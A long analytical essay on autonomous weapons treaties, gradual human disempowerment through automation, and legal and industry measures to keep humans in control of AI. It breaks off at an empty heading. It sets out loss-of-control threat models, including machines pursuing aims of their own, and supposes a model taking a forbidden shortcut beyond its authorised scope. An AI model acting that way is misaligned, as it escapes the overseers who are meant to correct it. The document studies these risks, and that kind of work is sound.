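The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as set out in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

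About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported. Even Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival with drones, was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. But a treaty that Russia refused to join would do little to protect Ukraine, which would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had not.

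Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with enforcing a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for human approval could have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and its owner could change which way it operates after the inspectors had left.

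### Would commanders still have anything to decide?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, expects partial human oversight to "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". *Smithsonian* cites the precedent of unrestricted submarine warfare, which the United States objected to when Germany practiced it in the First World War but adopted against Japan after Pearl Harbor. The strategist Peter W. Singer explained that Americans changed their minds "because we were losing". This supports Russell's view that armed forces abandon restraints under pressure. However, people in command chose to abandon this one, so the precedent is much better evidence that drone operators will lose control than that commanders will.

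A commander could also keep the position but stop making real decisions. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that as commanders have to decide faster, they have less time to understand a machine's reasoning and feel pressure to decide anyway. He suspects that inexperienced leaders would defer to the machine more than experienced ones would.

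According to the Washington Post report, the US military used Anthropic's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A single team reviewing all of them could hardly have done more than glance at each one, but 50 teams sharing the work equally would have had about 72 minutes per target. Without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how many targets they rejected, we can't tell whether human judgement had much effect.

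Kahn thinks critics put too much weight on having a person in the loop. She gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer flies that part better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible. She argues that armed forces are well placed to manage AI because they can test systems, train the people who use them and assign blame when something goes wrong. The comparison is persuasive for flying the aircraft but less so for choosing targets, because an enemy in combat will look for ways to make the software fail, whereas nobody is trying to trick the computer during a catapult launch.

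That danger is also the best reason to expect commanders to resist weapons they can't predict, because a swarm that an enemy can turn against the side that launched it is worse than no swarm. The 2012 directive listed cyber attacks and degraded communications among the possible causes of unintended attacks. When the Pentagon began to revise the directive, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire. NSPM-11 requires American military AI to be reliable and controllable, even though American diplomats struck "predictable" and "reliable" from the Geneva text. The most likely explanation is that the US government wants predictable weapons but doesn't want a treaty that lets others judge whether it has them.

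Armed forces might also redesign command so that people make fewer but better decisions. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose compulsory human checkpoints whenever a conflict is about to escalate, a record of every decision for investigators to check later, and a level of autonomy that commanders adjust to the risk. If a weapon selects its own targets, people would exercise judgement earlier, when they design it and authorise its mission. Annett and Giordano warn that software can narrow a commander's options before human review begins, so a checkpoint helps only if the reviewer can still ask for an option the machine did not offer.

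Annett and Giordano's proposal gives high-risk decisions more human attention and urgent decisions more autonomy, but many decisions in war are both high-risk and urgent. A missile battery that detects what may be an incoming attack has seconds to respond, and a wrong response could start a larger war. Annett and Giordano have not tested the design in an exercise. The most useful test would include jammed links and an opponent that used no checkpoints.

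For now, the Pentagon is building a large human organisation around its autonomous weapons. It plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a nominee by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo also calls for guidance to the armed services on robotics career fields. These plans fit the view that people will keep choosing the aims of war, but operators could still lose most of their say over individual strikes, because a robotics officer could be responsible for five drones or five thousand.

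## Would people lose control once their work was no longer needed?

If machines took over nearly all work, people could keep their votes and property but would lose one of the main ways of defending them, which is refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. Driverless taxis have replaced drivers without weakening the companies that own the cars or the regulators who license them, but those companies and regulators belong to a society that still needs most people's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) considered what would happen to a society that did not. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power.

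### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also have to take people into account because they can't work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
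4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows richer can lobby for rules that make it richer still.
6. If they all drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

A state needs workers to produce things, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it. Its rulers therefore have selfish reasons to build schools and hospitals and to avoid making too many people angry. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this need protects people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines removed the need, people would have only votes, laws and property rights to protect them.

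It is less obvious why votes would weaken, since the right to vote does not legally depend on a person's usefulness. The likely reason is that people would be less able to enforce that right. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If it faced none of these, little would restrain it except its officials' respect for the law.

Being needed doesn't protect people by itself. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates depend on foreign workers who can't vote there. People gain leverage when they can withhold something that others need. The idea that people keep control because their work is needed therefore helps more in explaining how automation could remove a protection than in explaining how people won their rights.

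### Strikes, desertion and refusal to repair

Cotra's measure H, the share of output lost if everyone stopped work, also roughly measures the damage a general strike can do. While H is 100%, a strike that everyone joins stops the economy. If H fell to 20%, owners would keep 80% of their output and could wait until the strikers ran out of savings. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and unions to lose their power in this way.

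Software alone wouldn't reduce H that far, because electricians, miners and lorry drivers could still bring everything to a halt. They might gain leverage for a while. Binder thinks more people could go to work in factories during the first boom in robot production, and Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages rise with automation before they collapse. People might therefore have the most bargaining power shortly before they lost it, when high pay gave them little reason to demand new protections.

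Even governments funded mainly by oil have depended on people to produce it. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off most of the country's exports, which helped bring down the Shah. If machines had run the wells and repaired one another, the government would have kept its oil income.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Kulveit and colleagues count this ability to refuse among the checks that automated security forces would remove.

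Automation weakens people's ability to block illegal orders by refusing to cooperate, even if a few people still have to give the orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. All 20 will comply only about 12% of the time. If autonomous weapons reduce the number of officers to two, both will comply 81% of the time. Real refusals tend to spread from one unit to the next, which makes a large force even harder to use against its own population.

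Rulers would also have less military reason to look after a large population. In Binder's account, an automated economy could build weapons without defence workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with few people but a large automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous country without one.

### Are oil states a preview?

Binder compares this future with states that live on oil revenue. Rulers of these states don't depend on taxes, so they can ignore their people, and he says they often do. He argues that full automation could put every state in this position. He also mentions horses, which worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Oil states are a better guide to what would happen to people with votes, property and lawyers, since horses never had any of these.

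Some evidence supports Binder. *Declining oil production leads more democratic governments*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, compares countries' democracy scores before and after their oil output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, the average score was about nine percentage points above the trend. Governments may become more accountable when they need other sources of income. But the effect came mainly from countries whose output peaked after 1980, so it may depend on the period as well as on oil.

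Other cases show that resource wealth doesn't have to end accountability. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while income from natural resources helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Norway found oil in 1969, after more than 150 years with a parliament, and remained a democracy. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had ruling families before oil money arrived, and they still do. Oil income may mostly help the existing political system survive.

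The oil states show that good institutions can survive a great deal of unearned income, which is some encouragement for countries that are democracies when automation arrives. But they can't show whether those institutions would survive full automation, because no accountable government has ever done without its citizens' work altogether. Norway's government depends less on people because of oil, but it still needs teachers, nurses, soldiers and taxpayers.

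### Dependence that is too costly to reverse

The loss of leverage would matter less if people could switch the machines off and go back to work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, explains how this option could disappear. Once companies run by AI set the pace, their rivals need AI to keep up. Systems that began by writing emails eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armed forces could not give up AI either, because they would be outmatched without it. Each step saves enough time or money to seem sensible, so people give up power without ever deciding to.

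Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. But the grid shows that people can depend on something completely and still control it. Engineers can replace any part of it, and governments regulate the companies that run it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it. People who can still make binding decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement have not reached that point, however much they have delegated. The high cost of switching the systems off is therefore less worrying if people can change one part of an automated economy while the rest keeps running.

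### Would owners stay in control?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, gives a more detailed version of AI Impacts' objection that owning superior software doesn't seem to disempower anyone. Davidson argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also argues that competition wouldn't force owners to hand over their property. They could tell the machines to make as much money as possible and never check on them again, so keeping ownership wouldn't slow the machines down.

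This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it is less reassuring for people who live on wages and own little. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would have significant income from capital, and he expects economic power to become highly concentrated.

If the economy grew to ten times its present size, a 10% tax would raise as much as today's entire output, so governments could easily afford to support people whose work was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden to the state, which would have to keep paying these people even though it no longer needed them.

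The writer Beren Millidge argues that owning property may not protect people from losing control either. During rapid technological change, it is hard to own a share of whatever will grow next. Someone whose wealth was all in office buildings could end up with a negligible part of an economy that consisted mostly of robot factories. Today, people who lose their savings can usually still earn a wage. If their work were no longer needed, they would depend more on their property rights.

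In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) says he often hears people defend one safeguard by pointing to another. They expect the state to redistribute income. When he explains why the state might stop caring, they expect culture and democratic institutions to prevent that, and when he questions those, they point back to the economy or the government. He considers each reply reasonable by itself but thinks automation would weaken all the safeguards at once.

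If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. If the same cause makes them all fail, the chance could be one in ten. Kulveit's point is a strong reason not to multiply the probabilities as if the safeguards were independent, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is to fail.

### Would votes and rights be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that its proposal would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that protection against non-economic disempowerment has to be political, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

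Children, pensioners and many disabled people do no paid work, yet democracies still protect their rights, so a person doesn't have to be economically useful to have rights. But these groups live among working voters, who have children and expect to grow old themselves, so their example is weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is economically useful.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, argues that the framework of Kulveit and colleagues assumes institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the rest of the argument needs to be re-examined. People whose institutions already serve them badly would have less to lose from automation, but also weaker protection against it.

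Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised opposition. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could similarly cause political upheaval before the technology arrives.

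If such a backlash began while people still drove the lorries and maintained the power stations, they could strike to press their demands. After full automation, they would have to rely much more on votes and persuasion. Jedlička claims only that resistance could make events branch or reverse in ways the gradual scenarios leave out, not that it would succeed. Davidson is more hopeful. He thinks a gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI.

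### Would some human work stay valuable?

According to the theory of comparative advantage, people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose a robot can build 100 motors or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can build 5 motors or clean 2 rooms. For each room it cleans, the robot builds 10 fewer motors. The person builds only 2.5 fewer, so total output is highest when the person cleans and the robot builds.

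This guarantees the person something useful to do, but not a living wage. The person cleans a fifth as many rooms as a robot, so nobody who could hire a robot would pay them more than a fifth as much. If owners can always get more robots at the same cost, the hourly wage *w* has an upper limit:

*w* ≤ *c* · max(*hᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

Here *c* is the cost of an hour of robot time, and *hᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the amounts of task *i* that a person and a robot can do in an hour. If an hour of robot time cost $2, the cleaner would earn at most 40 cents an hour. Comparative advantage could support much higher wages only while robots, or the computers that run them, remained scarce.

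The limit doesn't apply when customers insist on a person. Binder mentions babysitting and singing as jobs that people may want other people to keep doing, and such jobs might pay well in a very rich economy. But they would give workers far less leverage than income, because a strike by singers couldn't cut off the electricity. People who did the last essential physical task would have much more leverage, at least until a machine could do it.

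### Whom would obedient machines obey?

Davidson thinks most plausible versions of the argument either require misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what people intended) or end with a few people holding power. If the AI were aligned and truthful, the leaders of the main companies and governments could ask it whether they were about to lose control. There would be only dozens of them, so he thinks they could probably agree to prevent it. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

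Kulveit questions whose instructions an aligned AI would follow. A powerful company or government will probably build the most capable systems, although people often picture an aligned AI as an assistant that serves each person individually. By the time those systems exist, weaker AI will already have changed how that company or government works and whom it needs.

Obedient machines could even make things worse for everyone who isn't giving the orders. A perfectly obedient drone would carry out an order to fire on a crowd that a soldier might refuse. Reliable machines would help somebody stay in charge, but most people would be safer only if they had some way to control that person.

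### Three ways to lose control

The same loss of leverage could lead to three quite different outcomes:

| Outcome | Do the machines follow instructions? | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A few people control the machines | Yes | They own or command most of the machines, and nobody else can make them share power |
| Nobody effectively controls the machines | Mostly, but each system serves a narrow goal | Competition or dependence keeps leaders from changing course, even when they dislike the result |
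| The machines pursue aims of their own | No | The machines can act on those aims, and people can't stop or replace them |

Control by a few people requires the fewest new assumptions. Nobody has to stage a coup, because those who already own the machines could gain control through markets alone. Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. After everyone else had lost their leverage, the owners and commanders would still control the machines, and something else would have to happen for them to lose that control too.

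*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how everyone might gradually lose control. People keep their votes and formal authority, but power moves to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". Each time officials leave people out of a decision, people become less able to judge or challenge the next one.

Davidson doubts this outcome but tries to construct a convincing scenario for it. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival powers. Companies gain an advantage from AI that doesn't seek power but spends some resources on goals of no value to people. Their owners adopt beliefs that excuse this, and ask for AI that plays down the risks. People who refuse to take part keep some control, but their share of the economy shrinks. The scenario requires leaders to keep competing for years when they could agree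 to stop.

Formal authority can outlast real power. The British government acts in the King's name, though he decides almost nothing. But the monarchy's history is weak evidence that everyone could lose control quietly, because British monarchs lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, and other people gained it.

The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: actively exercising power over them (domination), undermining their power to get things they want (incapacitation), and playing the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Machines that did exactly as their owners asked could still disenfranchise most people. Domination fits more naturally with machines that act on aims of their own. To keep control, such machines would also need to be self-sufficient or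 find enough people willing to maintain them.

An AI system can exceed its limits without having aims of its own. Suppose a company found in internal tests that a new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and decided not to release it. The model might only have taken a forbidden shortcut in an assigned task. The company would also still have control in the most basic sense, because it could withhold the model and switch off the data centres, which people build, power and repair.

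## What could keep humans in charge after the gap has closed?

People can stay in charge of a robot that does its job better than they could, provided they can switch it off. The power to stop it can come from law, ownership or physical access. Several laws and proposals aim to preserve that power. Some would only delay the loss of control, because they weaken as the machines become more capable or more profitable. Others could in principle work however good the machines became, as long as somebody could still enforce them.

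### The EU's oversight rule

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The safeguards must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a more autonomous system should get stronger oversight.

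There is no evidence yet of how well this duty works, because it has not taken effect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component of products such as machinery. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cobalt says the dates were delayed because technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

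Many machines in physical roles will also fall outside the rule. The Act exempts military systems and affects cars only indirectly, through separate vehicle regulations. Software that only chooses which parcel a robot arm should pick is probably not a safety component.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the more basic objection that EU oversight law largely assumes a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. Supervisors lose skills they no longer practise, while the machine keeps improving. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The best AI model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for products begin in 2028, so a machine could overtake its supervisors before the oversight rule applies.

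Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, an operator who has six seconds for each parcel is unlikely to become more careful because a manual mentions automation bias.

The objection is much stronger against the power to override than against the stop button. A person can improve on a robot's choice of route only by knowing a better one, but anyone can see when a forklift is about to hit a colleague and needs to be stopped.

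### Writing a rule for a weaker supervisor

A better rule would test whether the supervisor improves the result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that a warehouse has a supervisor and a stop button, but they would need an experiment to find out whether the supervisor presses the button at the right time.

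An inspector could, for example, plant 200 harmless faults, such as parcels with the wrong label, among a month's real decisions. To pass, the supervisor might have to catch 80% of them without stopping more than 1% of correct decisions. The supervisor could be far worse than the robots at sorting parcels and still pass, because the inspector already knows the right answers. If the supervisor failed, the company would have to assign fewer robots to each person or slow the robots down. However, this test covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

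Lawmakers could also let supervisors stop a machine but not steer it. In the earlier veto example, with a 1% error rate and a loss of 100 per error, review produced a net loss of about 2.5 per decision, mainly because each wrong veto lost 100. If a wrong stop lost only 1, and watching used a tenth of the resources needed to review each decision, supervision would produce a net gain of about 0.4. This requires a safe way to stop. A warehouse robot can usually stand still safely, but a surgical robot can't do so halfway through an operation, and the Cruise robotaxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries by pulling over.

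People could also require AI systems to produce plans that are easier to check than to make. A person might never find the best order in which to lift 500 steel beams, but could check that no lift exceeds the crane's limit. This works for limits on weight, speed or location, but not for questions such as whether the building should be there at all. Owners and governments would have to keep making those decisions themselves.

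Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a street, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, a quarter get through, but the second person adds nothing if both simply trust the software. If each wrongly rejects 2% of the correct matches, together they reject about 4%.

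### Keeping operators in practice

The World Economic Forum article proposes that overseers show they can override the system and that employers give them regular practice without it. Airline pilots already have to pass regular simulator checks even though the autopilot handles most of a flight, which shows that an industry can sustain such a rule for decades.

It doesn't show that practice makes people good at supervising. The same article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation failed, even though they had other information they could have checked. Practice is probably more useful for keeping people able to do the work by hand, so that a city can suspend its robots without losing all its transport or deliveries.

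Training would weaken as practice became more expensive, so regulators would have to check operators' skills regularly. Even then, training can only slow the loss of human skill and can't enable people to keep up with machines that keep improving.

### Liability and licences

Liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by a machine it is responsible for, even if nobody at the company could do the machine's job. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with all AI regulations, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

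Liability gives owners a reason to keep humans in charge only while those humans reduce total harm. Suppose a fleet causes $1 million of damage a year without supervisors and $1.2 million with supervisors who sometimes overrule it wrongly. If the owner pays for all the damage, removing the supervisors saves $200,000 a year plus their wages. Strict liability would then speed up their removal, and courts might eventually consider it negligent to keep them.

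Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters they couldn't pay for. A company worth $1 billion that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm exposes other people to an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Since the company can lose no more than it is worth, its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. Compulsory insurance could narrow this difference, but no payout could compensate people for permanently losing control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own".

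A licence gives the government more direct control, because officials can withdraw it before a court rules. California's suspension of Cruise shows that this can work when software already drives without a person. Amodei wants authorities to have similar powers over the most capable AI models, so that they could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

Officials would still need to know when to act. Amodei proposes mandatory tests and audits, and independent evaluators with access close to that of employees. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts they would have much force. He reports that AI companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

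Dependence on the machines would also make it harder for a regulator to suspend a licence. The regulator could limit this problem by licensing several fleets with different owners and software. If five equal fleets served a city, suspending one would remove only a fifth of the journeys. But if all five used the same AI model, a serious fault in it could force the city to choose between suspending them all and accepting the danger. A licensing system is therefore more likely to last if it prevents any single fleet or model from becoming indispensable.

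### Reserving some work for people

A government could also keep people indispensable by legally requiring that certain jobs be done by a person, such as restarting a power station or connecting a new factory to the grid, even if a machine could do them better. Unlike supervisors, these workers would keep some of the leverage that comes from being able to refuse.

Such rules can survive long after they stop being necessary. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for more than seventy years, although drivers elsewhere managed without attendants. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. These laws preserved jobs but gave the attendants very little power. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have more power. They went on strike for three days in 2024, and the contract they ratified the next year limits full automation until 2030. But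 they won those limits while the ports still needed them, so their case doesn't show that reserving jobs for humans by law can give leverage to workers whom machines could replace.

The pressure to repeal such a rule would build as the economy grew. By Binder's arithmetic, a law that reserved one task in 20 for people would still allow 20-fold growth. If output could otherwise double every year, the law would reduce it by almost nothing for the first four years. After ten years, the economy could be about 1,000 times its original size without the law, but only 20 times with it, so owners could gain about 50-fold from repeal.

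Reserving a smaller task would reduce this pressure. If people had to do only one thousandth of the work, the limit would not bind for about ten years. But fewer people would then have the power to refuse, and they would be easier to bribe or threaten. The government could rotate the task among many citizens, as courts do with jury service. These citizens would also need to understand what they were approving, because a person who simply approves whatever an AI system recommends isn't much of a safeguard.

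### Approving updates in stages

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike then promised to release updates in stages. Some regulators already supervise updates to physical machines. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects a car's approved features and to return to the approval authority if it does.

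Regulators could require robot companies to install an update on 1% of the fleet, then 10%, and then the rest. Each stage would last long enough to compare how often robots have accidents or request help under the new version and the old one. Companies would have to keep the old version, and enough operators to run it, until the last stage ended.

A month's trial on a small part of a fleet would catch common faults much better than rare ones. If a fleet had 100,000 robots that each worked 20 hours a day, 1% of the fleet would work 600,000 hours in a month. If those robots had no serious accidents, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one per 200,000 hours. But the full fleet would work two million hours a day, so it could still have about ten serious accidents a day.

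Small trials can also miss problems that appear only at scale. A trial with 30 Waymo cars, for example, would not have revealed that a power cut could overwhelm the remote staff. A regulator could simulate such an emergency for the full fleet before allowing the last stage.

Staged approval mainly slows each change enough for people to notice some problems, but a series of successful updates could still remove the human role completely. Staged approval could last as a routine precaution if the approving authority kept the right to refuse an update and did more than process paperwork.

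### Slowing the development of AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began to improve itself faster than people could understand or control it, but weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

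Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. An expected penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice.

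Amodei's proposal of 30 November would legally require every company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose automation cut the time needed to build each model from 180 days to 30. If work on the next model had to stop during a 90-day wait, the total would be 120 days. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would bring the total to only 44 days.

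OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree not to pass certain capability thresholds until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Companies could base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

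OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, which would be relaxed as safety measures and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports his reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. If such limits held, they would help preserve the stable relationship between people and machines that oversight law assumes. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a robot could become much better at handling objects without getting better at predicting text.

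Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says even six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By that estimate, an American company acting alone could slow down for at most about a year before losing its lead over China.

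Outsiders have little way to check such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original start date and the delay, and that it decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Giving independent evaluators access can help. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

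A voluntary agreement may also break antitrust law. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework. Later that month, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes smaller companies that fear a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the antitrust problem, and a limit on capability alone would still let smaller companies catch up.

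None of these proposals limits the number of robots. If factories kept building them while AI development slowed, the next update that made robots more capable would reach a larger fleet. Slowing development therefore works much better alongside staged approval of updates.

### Would some country always say yes?

Binder argues that states could not prevent full automation for long. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and capable AI out of every other country. He concludes that "someone would say yes", because the temptation would never fade.

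States have restrained some valuable or dangerous technologies, with mixed results:

| Technology | What helped or hindered restraint | How well restraint held |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The fuel requires specialised plants that inspectors can monitor | Nine states have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 might by the 1970s |
| CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer | Few producers, affordable substitutes and trade limits on states outside the treaty | Production has almost ended; air measurements exposed illegal emissions from eastern China |
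| Chemical weapons | Limited value to well-armed states, and inspections of declared sites | States had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used such weapons after joining the ban |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories are easy to disguise, and the treaty has no inspections | The Soviet Union signed the ban and ran a large secret programme |

Robots share some of the features that helped. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, the supply of precision reducers is limited, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories that produced millions of robots would also be hard to hide from satellites. So a few governments could probably keep a small country from fully automating for some years by refusing to sell it parts and chips.

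But robots have none of the features that made CFCs easy to give up. No substitute offers the same gain, and a factory can use the same arm with or without human direction. Inspectors can count robots, but they can't see from outside which software controls them. Parts would also become harder to restrict as more countries learnt to make them. And a country could approach full automation without ever openly choosing it, by legally requiring one operator for every 20 robots, then for every 200, and later for every 20,000.

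Binder's claim is much stronger if the "someone" who says yes is a large industrial power. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need nearly seven doublings to produce as much as the whole world does today. That would take about seven years at Binder's main rate, and longer with the slow start he expects, so other countries would have time to respond. China, with roughly 30% of world manufacturing, would need fewer than two doublings.

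So an agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China, and neither has shown much enthusiasm. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, while China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has instead proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that AI can't escape human control. A negotiated freeze would at least address Binder's point about one-sided restraint. But it would still need a way to verify what is being trained in data centres, which can't be seen from outside, even though data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories.

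### Using the time

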